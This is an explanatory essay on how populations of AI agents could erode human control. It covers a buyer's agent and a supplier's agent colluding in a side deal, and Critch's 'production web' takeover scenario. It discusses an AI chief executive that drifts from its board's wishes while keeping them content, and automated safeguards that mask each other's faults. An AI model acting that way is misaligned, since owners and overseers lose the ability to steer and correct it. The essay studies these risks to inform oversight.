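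An owner of both inspectors can at least change both agents' rewards. If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent make a side deal, each firm can change only its own agent's reward. For instance, if both firms reward their agents for the number of contracts they close, the two agents could do well by accepting each other's terms without much argument. A firm might not know that it needed to change its agent's reward, because a quick agreement looks much like an efficient one.

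### Who speaks for whom

People with weaker agents may have less influence over the terms that emerge. In Anthropic's Project Deal, a folding bike sold for less when the weaker model was selling it, and other items followed the same pattern. Across 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the market, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences were substantial because the median price was only $12. Tougher instructions did not appear to make up for a weaker model. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on the prices it got, once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices set by employees who gave that instruction.

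Stronger models may also shape the conventions that weaker ones adopt. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed equal numbers of larger and smaller models from the same family in a naming game with no reward for agreeing. Each model started with its own meaningless label in memory. By chance, the larger model's label would win 50% of games, but it won 67% in two families, and 81% and 83% in the other two. When three models of similar size from different families played, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of games, close to an even split.

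Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to whichever label is most common in their memory, so they keep repeating their own label while smaller models waver. Nobody has shown that this advantage carries over from meaningless labels to contract terms, where owners have something to lose and can tell their agents to refuse.

People who write without a model may also be at a disadvantage, because Laurito and colleagues found that language models prefer machine-written descriptions. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of their experiments, found that the models shared this preference but did not detectably favor their own writing over that of other models. A seller could therefore gain by using almost any model, whichever one the buyer's agent runs on.

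*Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit such biases in shopping agents. Their strategies complemented each other, so shoppers lost out even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

### When early arrivals set the rules

Baronchelli observes that an owner authorises the bargains its agent makes, but nobody authorises the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of such bargains. Later arrivals may have to accept those terms even if they would have chosen others. This *lock-in* can happen with a registry of trusted agents, a reputation system or a simple custom.

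Suppose two registries list trustworthy agents, and each newcomer joins one with a probability equal to that registry's share of existing members. If both start with one member, every long-run split between them is equally likely, so early luck decides which becomes larger. If one starts with nine members and the other with one, the smaller registry has only a one in 512 chance of gaining a lasting majority. The larger one needn't be better run or cheaper. If newcomers favour it more strongly than its share suggests, it can end up with everyone.

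Reputations can shut out newcomers in a similar way. If every buyer's agent insists on a seller with at least 50 completed sales, a new seller can never make a first sale. Human shoppers sometimes try an unfamiliar shop, but agents that all follow the same cautious rule may not. A wealthy seller could get around the rule by paying for early sales or buying an established firm, while a small café with better coffee might not be able to afford either.

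False identities make it cheaper to capture such a system. Suppose a registry has 1,000 honest members, gives each registered agent a vote on its rules and charges £1 to join. One owner could gain a majority by registering 1,001 agents for £1,001. Raising the fee to £50 would raise the price of control to about £50,000, but every small café would also have to pay £50, and a large firm might still find that cheap. Giving each owner one vote would solve this problem only if the registry could identify the owners, and Moltbook couldn't even identify which of its agents were real.

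Reid and colleagues list the capture of shared infrastructure as one way populations of agents could fail. Experiments support parts of this concern. In the naming game, settled conventions usually persisted until a committed minority overturned them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the pull of the majority stayed about the same or strengthened slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, so a convention may be no easier to dislodge in a larger population. But the claim that early or wealthy agents will lock in the rules of a whole economy is still a conjecture, since agents in the experiments couldn't start a rival registry and their owners couldn't take a dispute to court.

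Lock-in does little harm when the options are equally good. It makes no difference to the coffee buyer whether the day or the month comes first, as long as everyone writes dates the same way, and a settled rule saves each new firm from negotiating its own. Lock-in is more troubling when the rule favours those who were there first, since they have the most influence over it and the least reason to change it. Newcomers have a better chance if agents can belong to several registries and carry their sales records between them, because agents can then try a new registry without giving up the old one.

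## Could people lose control without any agent disobeying?

A café that joins an established registry late has to accept rules that earlier members made. Some researchers fear that even if no agent rebels, people in general could end up in this position, living in an economy that suits automated firms and that nobody can change any more.

### The production web

The best-known version is a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies start selling software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, messages and staff relations, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do almost all their work. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

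The most automated firms close deals fastest with one another, because neither side has to wait for a person. Mines, builders, utilities and robot factories increasingly trade among themselves, until the group supplies everything it needs and can run without outsiders. Critch calls this group a *production web*.

For years it looks like a success, with goods becoming very cheap and workers who lose their jobs getting generous retirement packages. But the firms have stopped using banks, so regulators have no payment records to follow. It is also hard to prove in court that a company harms consumers when it sells them almost everything at low prices. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms for their basic needs and can't stop them. The firms gradually use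 up or ruin things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch then retells the story with other characters but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves and keep the firms as customers, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then grow rich by loosening their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence.

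### A process that survives a change of cast

Critch uses these variations to explain what he calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*, a course of events that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step and that recovers when somebody disturbs part of it. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people can take the lead along the way, and if one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Someone who wanted to keep one member out of the restaurant might find it easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

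In the production web, the process is competition to produce more. Whenever a firm slows down to consult people, faster rivals take its customers, and the economy returns to its course. If Critch is right, switching off or retraining one firm's agents would achieve little, because another firm's agents would take over their role. He therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure and create better ways to cooperate, as well as give agents better goals.

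Such a process can also be good for people. In the simulated markets of Bichler and colleagues, competition kept prices low almost regardless of which programs were selling.

The same author wrote every version of the story, so the fact that they all end the same way doesn't show that the ending is likely. Every version also assumes that firms quickly adopt the most efficient method. Real companies can stay inefficient for decades if they are large enough, and customers sometimes refuse to deal with a machine.

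### Would a loyal company let this happen?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the main objection in the discussion under Critch's post. He supposed that each company's AI serves its shareholders. Such an AI would still automate everything, trade at full speed and reinvest most of the profit. But the company's wealth belongs to the shareholders, and a loyal AI would use it as they wish. If food or clean air ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. It would also explain to the board where things were heading. Christiano asked at which point in the story a loyal AI would make a decision that hurt its owners.

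Critch gave the example of a company board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive. The meetings keep the AI's decisions close to what the board wants, but they take time, and rivals that meet less often pull ahead. So the board tells the AI to consult it less. The AI warns that it will then make more decisions the board wouldn't have made, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes they would all slow down, but nobody manages to arrange it, and competition law may even hinder such an agreement.

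Christiano replied that this AI is simply misaligned. It keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants, and he considers this a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He expects companies to settle for an AI that is aligned enough to keep them competitive, even if that isn't enough to keep people in charge.

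Some of this disagreement is about words. Christiano and Critch both accept that if everyone ends up in a system they all think is bad, they have failed to reach a bargain. But the choice of words affects what researchers work on. Christiano expects more from making each AI faithful to its user, while Critch expects more from helping companies and countries reach agreements.

### The price of staying in charge

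The dispute about words stems from a disagreement about how much growth owners give up if they insist on keeping control. Christiano thinks it is very little. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income saved, their share would fall by only about 31%.

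The same calculation works for other handicaps. If an owner's wealth grows at a fraction *k* of the normal rate, it grows by a factor of 10,000 to the power *k* in the time everyone else's grows 10,000-fold.

| Owner's growth rate, compared with others' | Growth of the owner's wealth | What remains of the owner's original share |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,120-fold | 91% |
| 96% | 6,918-fold | 69% |
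| 90% | 3,981-fold | 40% |
| 75% | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| 50% | 100-fold | 1% |

Christiano has a strong case if the main cost is feeding and housing people, since a very rich economy could do that with a tiny part of its output. Critch is more worried about the time lost while people decide. A trading firm that takes a day over decisions its rivals make in a second might be in the bottom row or below it, while a firm whose board reviews only the few largest decisions might be near the top. Nobody in the discussion had measured how much these delays hurt firms, and the effect probably varies a good deal between industries.

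Carl Shulman, another participant, thought that governments would step in long before the end of Critch's story. The United States, its allies and China control most of the world economy, and they regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn them that they and everyone else were going to die. The leaders would then want to reach an agreement for the same reason they have avoided nuclear war. Shulman added that this might not work if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

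Critch replied that people might lose control in steps that were each too small to make leaders call a meeting. He put the chance that such a race between cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more. By 2024, he saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction, according to a passage quoted in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Both figures are his personal judgements.

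Shulman's argument makes it hard to believe that governments with honest advisers would let humanity drift into extinction without realizing it. The argument is less reassuring about people losing influence in a way that kills nobody and makes those in power richer.

### Why institutions serve people at all

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, these institutions need people to do their work, so they would fail if they neglected people for long. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on human work.

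Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and more of the economy might produce things for AI systems, such as computing power.

States need their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats their families risks a coup. A state that replaced its officials and soldiers with AI, and got its revenue from taxing AI companies, would have much less to fear from its citizens.

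The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023 and did little harm. News stories about users' conversations with Sydney became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

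These institutions may correct one another, for instance when voters make the state restrain companies, but companies can also influence voters and the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the government for their living and it no longer needs their taxes.

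### How strong are the links?

The link between automation and wages is hard to test early. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe. A falling labour share would not settle the matter either, because in US businesses it had already dropped by several percentage points in the decade after 2000, before modern AI. Low wages alone would not make the economy ignore people, since businesses serve anyone with an income, including pensioners and shareholders who do not work for theirs.

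The nearest real comparison for the state is with *rentier states*, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens. But those citizens have little say in how they are governed, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

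Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil did not generally make governments more authoritarian. The institutions a country has when the money arrives therefore seem to matter. This supports the advice in *Position* to pass the tax while governments still need their citizens. But oil states have always needed human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

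*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that loss of control starts with culture, because people govern the economy and the state by the values they get from it. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The experimental evidence is less clear. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election, and found no significant change in how polarised the users were. But three months is short, and everyone around those users still had algorithmic feeds.

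*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort an individual user's beliefs, replace their values or push them into actions they wouldn't otherwise choose. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. With hundreds of millions of users, that is still a lot of people, but the finding doesn't show that society as a whole is losing influence.

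The study also suggests that before agents compete with people directly, people who use AI assistants will compete with people who don't. If the assisted teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects the assistant's values more than their own, important work could drift away from what people want even though a person approves all of it. Counting the decisions that still have a human in charge would not reveal this drift.

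### Owners, voters, courts and crowds

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owning the machines would protect people for long. They accept that shareholders might stay rich, and call this outcome *relative disempowerment*, in which people live well but have a shrinking part in decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI firms outbid them for land and energy. They cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect, because the landowners lost their influence to other people and could have bought shares in the new industries. An AI that invested faithfully for its owner would buy such shares. But many people own very little, and even the rich need courts that will enforce their claims.

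A person's vote counts the same however economically useful they are. Pensioners do little paid work, for example, but politicians still court them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law is. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes or cooperation would also lose less by curbing their rights. This explains how a government could come to ignore voters, but it doesn't show that one would as long as politicians want to keep their jobs and votes are counted honestly.

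Parliaments could pass laws that reserve certain decisions for people or limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues propose both, but mainly as stopgaps. The more profit such a law prevents, the more companies gain by getting around it, and countries without the law may grow faster.

They also hope for AI delegates that argue faithfully for people's interests, a view close to Shulman's. But good advice doesn't always free someone from a bad situation. An agent may warn a café owner that the whole street is becoming dependent on software nobody understands, and she may still have to use it to keep up with the café next door. As with the shared database, the choice that is best for each person can be bad for the group. Honest advice is more useful to a few governments that can make a deal.

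Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual loss of control include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people's resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI. The workers now threatened are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects their paths to diverge and doubts that any loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent.

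This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness much less plausible. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and the checks that institutions place on one another. Resistance can also fail. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. Those soldiers could have refused to go, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would remove this last check.

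### What happens when one company slows down

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei made the announcement in a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

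The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later as a result, and said this was probably slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group had recently forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress a good deal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

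The estimate is so small because the model assumes that research continues during the delay. As Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the model treats progress as growth in *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute AI needs to reach each milestone, partly by extrapolating how much AI already speeds up programmers. When AI speeds up research, the next milestone arrives sooner.

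In a model like this, the main loss from starting pretraining late is the extra speed that the new AI would have given to research. If the new AI would make research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late sets research back by about two and a half days, because the researchers keep working with the previous AI during the delay.

A repeated delay has a larger effect. Amodei also said that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable models. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI took over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested as a legal requirement, would postpone it by about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone a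 later milestone, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait would postpone it by 126 days. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

Critics think all this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a related idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, a shared limit on how well pretrained models may predict text. They think it would help but would leave companies free to improve their models in other ways.

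The figure of two to three days supports only part of Critch's claim that little changes when one participant holds back. In the model, the effect is small mainly because Anthropic's own research continues, not because a rival overtakes it. The figure also doesn't account for what Anthropic wanted the time for. If better security stopped someone from stealing the AI model, the six weeks would have been worthwhile even if they didn't delay dangerous capabilities at all.

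The estimate doesn't show what would happen if one company stopped its research altogether. Lifland would like a pause in AI research as soon as possible, but expects that making the risk very small would take many years. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a pause that long probably requires an international agreement.

### Sudden disasters and slow losses

Agents that follow orders can also cause a disaster within minutes. Critch imagines two hostile countries, each with an AI system that watches for an attack and retaliates automatically. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people read each system's reports but have orders to retaliate whenever it reports an attack, so the result is the same. Better sensors would help, and so would a rule that gave both sides time to check whether an attack was real.

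A slow loss of influence has no such moment, and living standards might rise the whole time. The two can also combine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how many smaller disruptions could weaken a society until a single event makes it collapse.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from *permanent disempowerment*, in which people may remain numerous and prosperous but have lost any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and have no realistic way to get it back. The lack of a way back is important because people hand over decisions all the time. A café owner whose agent has ordered the coffee for ten years has not lost control if she can still change its instructions, find another supplier or do the ordering herself.

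Many of the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose track how much people have handed over to AI, such as the share of major company decisions it makes, the amount it spends without supervision and the complexity of new laws. A healthy society could score high on all of these, so telling healthy delegation from a loss of influence also requires asking what would happen if people tried to take a decision back.

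| What an observer sees | Healthy delegation | Loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Owners rarely overrule their agents | Overruling works when they try it, and costs little | Overruling would put them out of business |
| Few people still do the work themselves | Enough of them keep the skill to judge the results and take over | Nobody learns the skill, because everyone expects AI to do the work |
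| AI drafts most new laws | Legislators can explain the laws and repeal them | Officials have to ask an AI what the law is |
| The state lives on taxes from AI companies | Elections still change who pays and who benefits | Elections change the government but not its policies |

Companies could test the first two rows with a drill. A bank might switch off its agents for one day a month and record the cost and how long its staff took to do the work. A steady rise in the cost would be a warning, even if the agents had never made a mistake. But a firm can test only its own side of a deal. The café owner may still know how to order coffee by telephone, but her suppliers may no longer have anyone to take the call.

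## How have other systems without a central authority fared?

Bank supervisors, electricity companies, network engineers and farmers have all run systems in which each party controlled only its own part. Some have lasted for centuries, and others have collapsed in an afternoon. In each case it helps to ask who could see the whole system, who could stop a failure, what worked or failed, and what people changed afterwards.

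### Safe banks in an unsafe system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked banks one at a time. According to Policy Exchange's *Financial Policy, Monetary Policy and Macroprudential Regulation* (2011), they assumed that if every bank was safe, the whole system would be too. This assumption does not always hold.

Suppose a bank owns £100 million of bonds, bought with £95 million of borrowed money and £5 million of its own capital. Its supervisor requires capital of at least 5% of assets. If the bonds lose 1% of their value, the bank has only £4 million of capital left, which is enough for £80 million of bonds. It therefore sells £19 million of bonds and repays some of its debt. This is prudent, and one bank's sale hardly moves the price.

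Now suppose 50 banks own the same bonds. Each sells £19 million of them at the same time, which pushes the price down by another 1%. Each bank loses a further £0.8 million, has £3.2 million of capital left and must sell another £15.2 million of bonds. Every supervisor has enforced the rule correctly, yet every bank has less capital than if nobody had sold. Danielsson (2019), in *Financial Policy After the Crisis*, calls this kind of danger *endogenous* risk because it arises inside the financial system, whereas *exogenous* risk comes from outside.

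Institutions around the world owned the American mortgage securities that lost value in 2007 and 2008, so the risk seemed to be widely spread. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that officials "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated". A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives contracts would affect other firms. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, writes in Brookings' *Regulatory Reform* that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic missed the risks building up in firms that behaved like banks but weren't legally banks.

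Nobody saw the whole system, but several authorities could have stopped parts of the build-up to the crisis. The Commission found that the Federal Reserve could have set stricter mortgage standards, and that the markets regulator could have made investment banks hold more capital. Firms could also choose which regulator supervised them, which rewarded the most lenient one. RTTNews' *Commission Cites "Widespread" Regulatory Failure As Cause Of Financial Crisis* reports that three members of the Commission dissented, calling it "too simplistic" to blame the crisis on too little regulation. They may be right about the amount of regulation, but more checks on individual banks would not have revealed how many depended on the same mortgages.

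After the crisis, governments turned to *macroprudential* supervision, which focuses on the stability of the whole financial system. Britain announced an interim Financial Policy Committee for this purpose in February 2011. Danielsson explains that the G20 group of large economies gave the international job to the Financial Stability Board. The Board handed the banking part to the Basel Committee, where national regulators agree on common standards.

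One of the new tools would have helped the 50 banks. Suppose they must hold 6% capital in good times, and the authority lowers the requirement to 5% when trouble starts. A 1% fall in the value of the bonds then leaves each bank with £5 million of capital and £99 million of bonds, so none has to sell. The Bank of England relaxed a requirement of this kind in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

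The same spiral can still start elsewhere. In September 2022, British pension funds that had in effect borrowed against government bonds had to sell them as prices fell, which drove prices down further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by buying about £19 billion of bonds. Its committee had examined this kind of borrowing years earlier, but that did not prevent the spiral because other regulators supervised the pension funds.

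### An hour of warning on the power grid

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost electricity, some for four days. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), North America had about 140 *control areas*, each with one operator that balanced supply and demand. Electricity flows along every available path, including across the boundaries between these areas, so 18 regional coordinators were supposed to monitor the grid more broadly.

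Under a strict safety rule known as *N−1*, operators had to keep the grid able to survive the loss of its most important line or power station. After any loss, they had 30 minutes to prepare it for the next one. At 15:05 that afternoon, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 such losses. In the next hour, three high-voltage lines belonging to FirstEnergy, a company in northern Ohio, touched overgrown trees and shut down one after another. FirstEnergy's operators didn't restore the safety margin because they didn't realise their alarm system had failed.

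The regional coordinator, MISO, oversaw 37 control areas but lacked live data from an important line, so it didn't notice FirstEnergy's trouble in time. It also lacked full authority over FirstEnergy, which hadn't signed the agreement granting it. The Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. MISO and the neighbouring coordinator had no joint procedure for responding when one of them spotted a danger in the other's area.

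At 16:05:57 another major line shut down, and its load moved to lines that couldn't carry it. By 16:12 the northeastern grid had broken into isolated pieces, many of them without power. For about an hour before the cascade began, operators could have cut off some customers around Cleveland to save the rest. Once it began, they had six minutes, too little time for people to work out what was happening. Automatic devices that disconnect lines to protect them from damage also helped spread the overload.

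Most of Québec kept its power. Its grid connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which pass on disturbances less readily than ordinary lines. The drawback is that the neighbours can't instantly make up the shortfall when Québec loses a power station.

The power grid already had a body that wrote safety standards before the blackout of August 14, 2003. The industry founded NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Council, in 1968 after an earlier blackout, but NERC relied on peer pressure and couldn't punish anyone. Its members voted on the standards and left some of them vague. NERC found seven violations of its standards in the events of that afternoon. Its report, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose".

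The Task Force's main recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversaw, according to a press release quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today*. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. The grid still has many operators, but from 2007 companies in the United States faced fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of the shared standards.

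Power grid rules cover only what regulators put in them. After a severe freeze in Texas in 2011, federal investigators recommended that power stations prepare better for the cold, but most of these preparations remained voluntary. Another freeze in February 2021 left more than four million Texan homes and businesses without power, and over 200 people died.

### An internet that nobody runs

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks that have agreed to exchange traffic. Engineers write common standards together, but can't force anyone to use them. Each network announces which addresses it can reach, and its neighbours generally accept the announcement, use it to decide where to send data, and pass it on. The internet could grow quickly because no central planner had to design every connection.

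On 2 November 1988, graduate student Robert Morris released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. It spread through two software flaws and weak passwords, according to *Internet Computer Virus* (1989), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. The worm usually checked whether a computer already had a copy, but about one time in seven it stayed anyway, so copies piled up until the machine could barely work. Within hours it reached up to 6,000 computers, which Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok*, puts at a tenth of the internet at the time.

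Nobody could see how far the worm had spread or order all the sites to act. Volunteers at several universities analyzed the program and circulated a fix, and most sites had removed the worm within two days. But many users had no idea whom to tell about it, and sites that disconnected to protect themselves couldn't receive emailed instructions. Within weeks, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports and spread fixes, though the team couldn't make anyone install them. Other countries and industries later founded similar teams, because one team could hardly serve everybody.

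Volunteers have also built infrastructure that the whole internet shares. When a browser connects to a website, it checks a *certificate*, which shows that it has reached the real site and not an impostor. Certificates used to cost money and took effort to get, so many sites did without them. In 2015 a non-profit organisation launched Let's Encrypt, which issues them automatically and for free. Before issuing one, it asks the applicant to place a particular code on the website and checks that the code is there. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% in 2015 to about 80% in 2020, partly because of Let's Encrypt.

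A few browser makers have power over this arrangement because they decide which issuers to trust. When hackers obtained false certificates from the Dutch issuer DigiNotar in 2011, the browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and it was bankrupt within weeks. An issuer that many sites depend on is harder to punish. In 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had made it skip a required check on about three million certificates. Under the industry's rules it had to cancel them all within days, but it left more than a million in place past the deadline so that the sites using them would keep working.

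The old trust between networks also remains a weakness. In 2008, Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement spread to other networks, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours. Engineers have since developed signatures that show which network may announce an address, but by 2024 these covered only about half of all routes, and they don't verify the rest of the path.

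Many services now rely on the same few companies. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists failures at Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft's cloud and the network company Cloudflare, all within about a month in late 2025. A single fault could stop services that seemed unrelated.

### Farmers and fishers who govern themselves

A *commons* is a resource that many people use, and what one person takes is no longer available to the others. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared fisheries, forests, pastures and water systems to find out why some communities managed theirs for centuries while others ruined them. She identified eight design principles in the systems that lasted. The irrigation canals around Valencia, in Spain, follow all eight.

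| Principle | How it works in Valencia |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land, which have had it since the Middle Ages |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Farmers take water in turn along each canal, and the procedure changes in a drought |
| Users can help to change the rules | The farmers on each canal meet every two or three years to elect officials |
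| Monitors answer to the users | The farmers pay the guards and can vote out the official in charge of them |
| Penalties start small and rise | Medieval fines were mostly a few pennies and depended on the offence |
| Quick and cheap settlement of disputes | A water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decides on the spot |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Farmers have written and enforced their own rules for centuries |
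| Larger systems have several layers | Each canal governs itself, and the heads of seven canals decide together when water is short |

Nearby Castellón had a similar system, and its records suggest that farmers mostly followed the rules. In the fifteenth century, about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water out of turn. The books list only about 200 thefts a year, or 0.8% of those 25,000 chances. Even if the guards missed three quarters of the thefts, farmers waited their turn about 97% of the time.

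Rotating turns on the canal worked without anyone having to see all of it. The farmer whose turn came next was waiting nearby and would be the first to lose water if the one before him took too long. He therefore had a strong reason to watch, and no one had to pay him to do it.

Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, also had ingenious rules. Its fishers used nets half a mile long, and the beach had room for only two at a time. They used the nets in a fixed order that gave every owner a turn at the best place and time of day. In two years there, the researcher Paul Alexander never saw a dispute about this order, although the village had three murders in that time.

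The fishers failed to limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets, a man with one share received 1/160 of the year's catch. If his two sons split the share, each got 1/320. If one of them instead helped build a 21st net, each had a full share and got 1/168. A family could therefore nearly double its sons' income by adding a net, mostly at other people's expense.

A 1933 law fixed the number of nets along that coast at the existing level, which was 32 in Mawelle, but officials didn't enforce it. By 1945 there were 71. Most fishers wanted a limit, but a few well-connected men persuaded politicians to register more nets, and in 1966 the police stayed for weeks to make sure that the newest 24 got their turns. Those 24 brought the total to 108, when 20 to 30 would have been enough. The villagers could see what was happening but had no power to keep newcomers out, and the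 officials who had that power gave way to their political friends.

In Ostrom's comparison, the systems that lasted followed all the principles that applied to them, while the failures followed three at most. This is weaker evidence for the principles than it seems, because she derived them from some of those lasting systems, and she called the list "quite speculative". The largest system had about 15,000 users, and each lay within one country. In the longest-lived communities, people expected their grandchildren to farm the same land.

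### Which lessons carry over to AI agents?

Grid operators in Ohio had only an hour of warning, and people overseeing agents may have even less. Reid and colleagues worry that problems between agents will multiply faster than people can step in. The grid's remedy of keeping a safety margin and deciding beforehand what to disconnect would suit agents well. Stock exchanges did something similar when they extended their circuit breakers after the Flash Crash. Among agents, though, losing a model or tool that thousands of them share would usually matter more than losing any single agent. A marketplace could test whether it would keep working if its main model provider stopped for a day. Nobody could run this test for the whole ecosystem, because there is no list of agents like the list of lines that grid operators have.

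Automatic safeguards need testing as well. Woods cites a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents in which some automated systems hid the faults of others, or compensated for them until the aircraft was in a state the crew struggled to recover from. A company that uses one agent to correct another could have the same problem.

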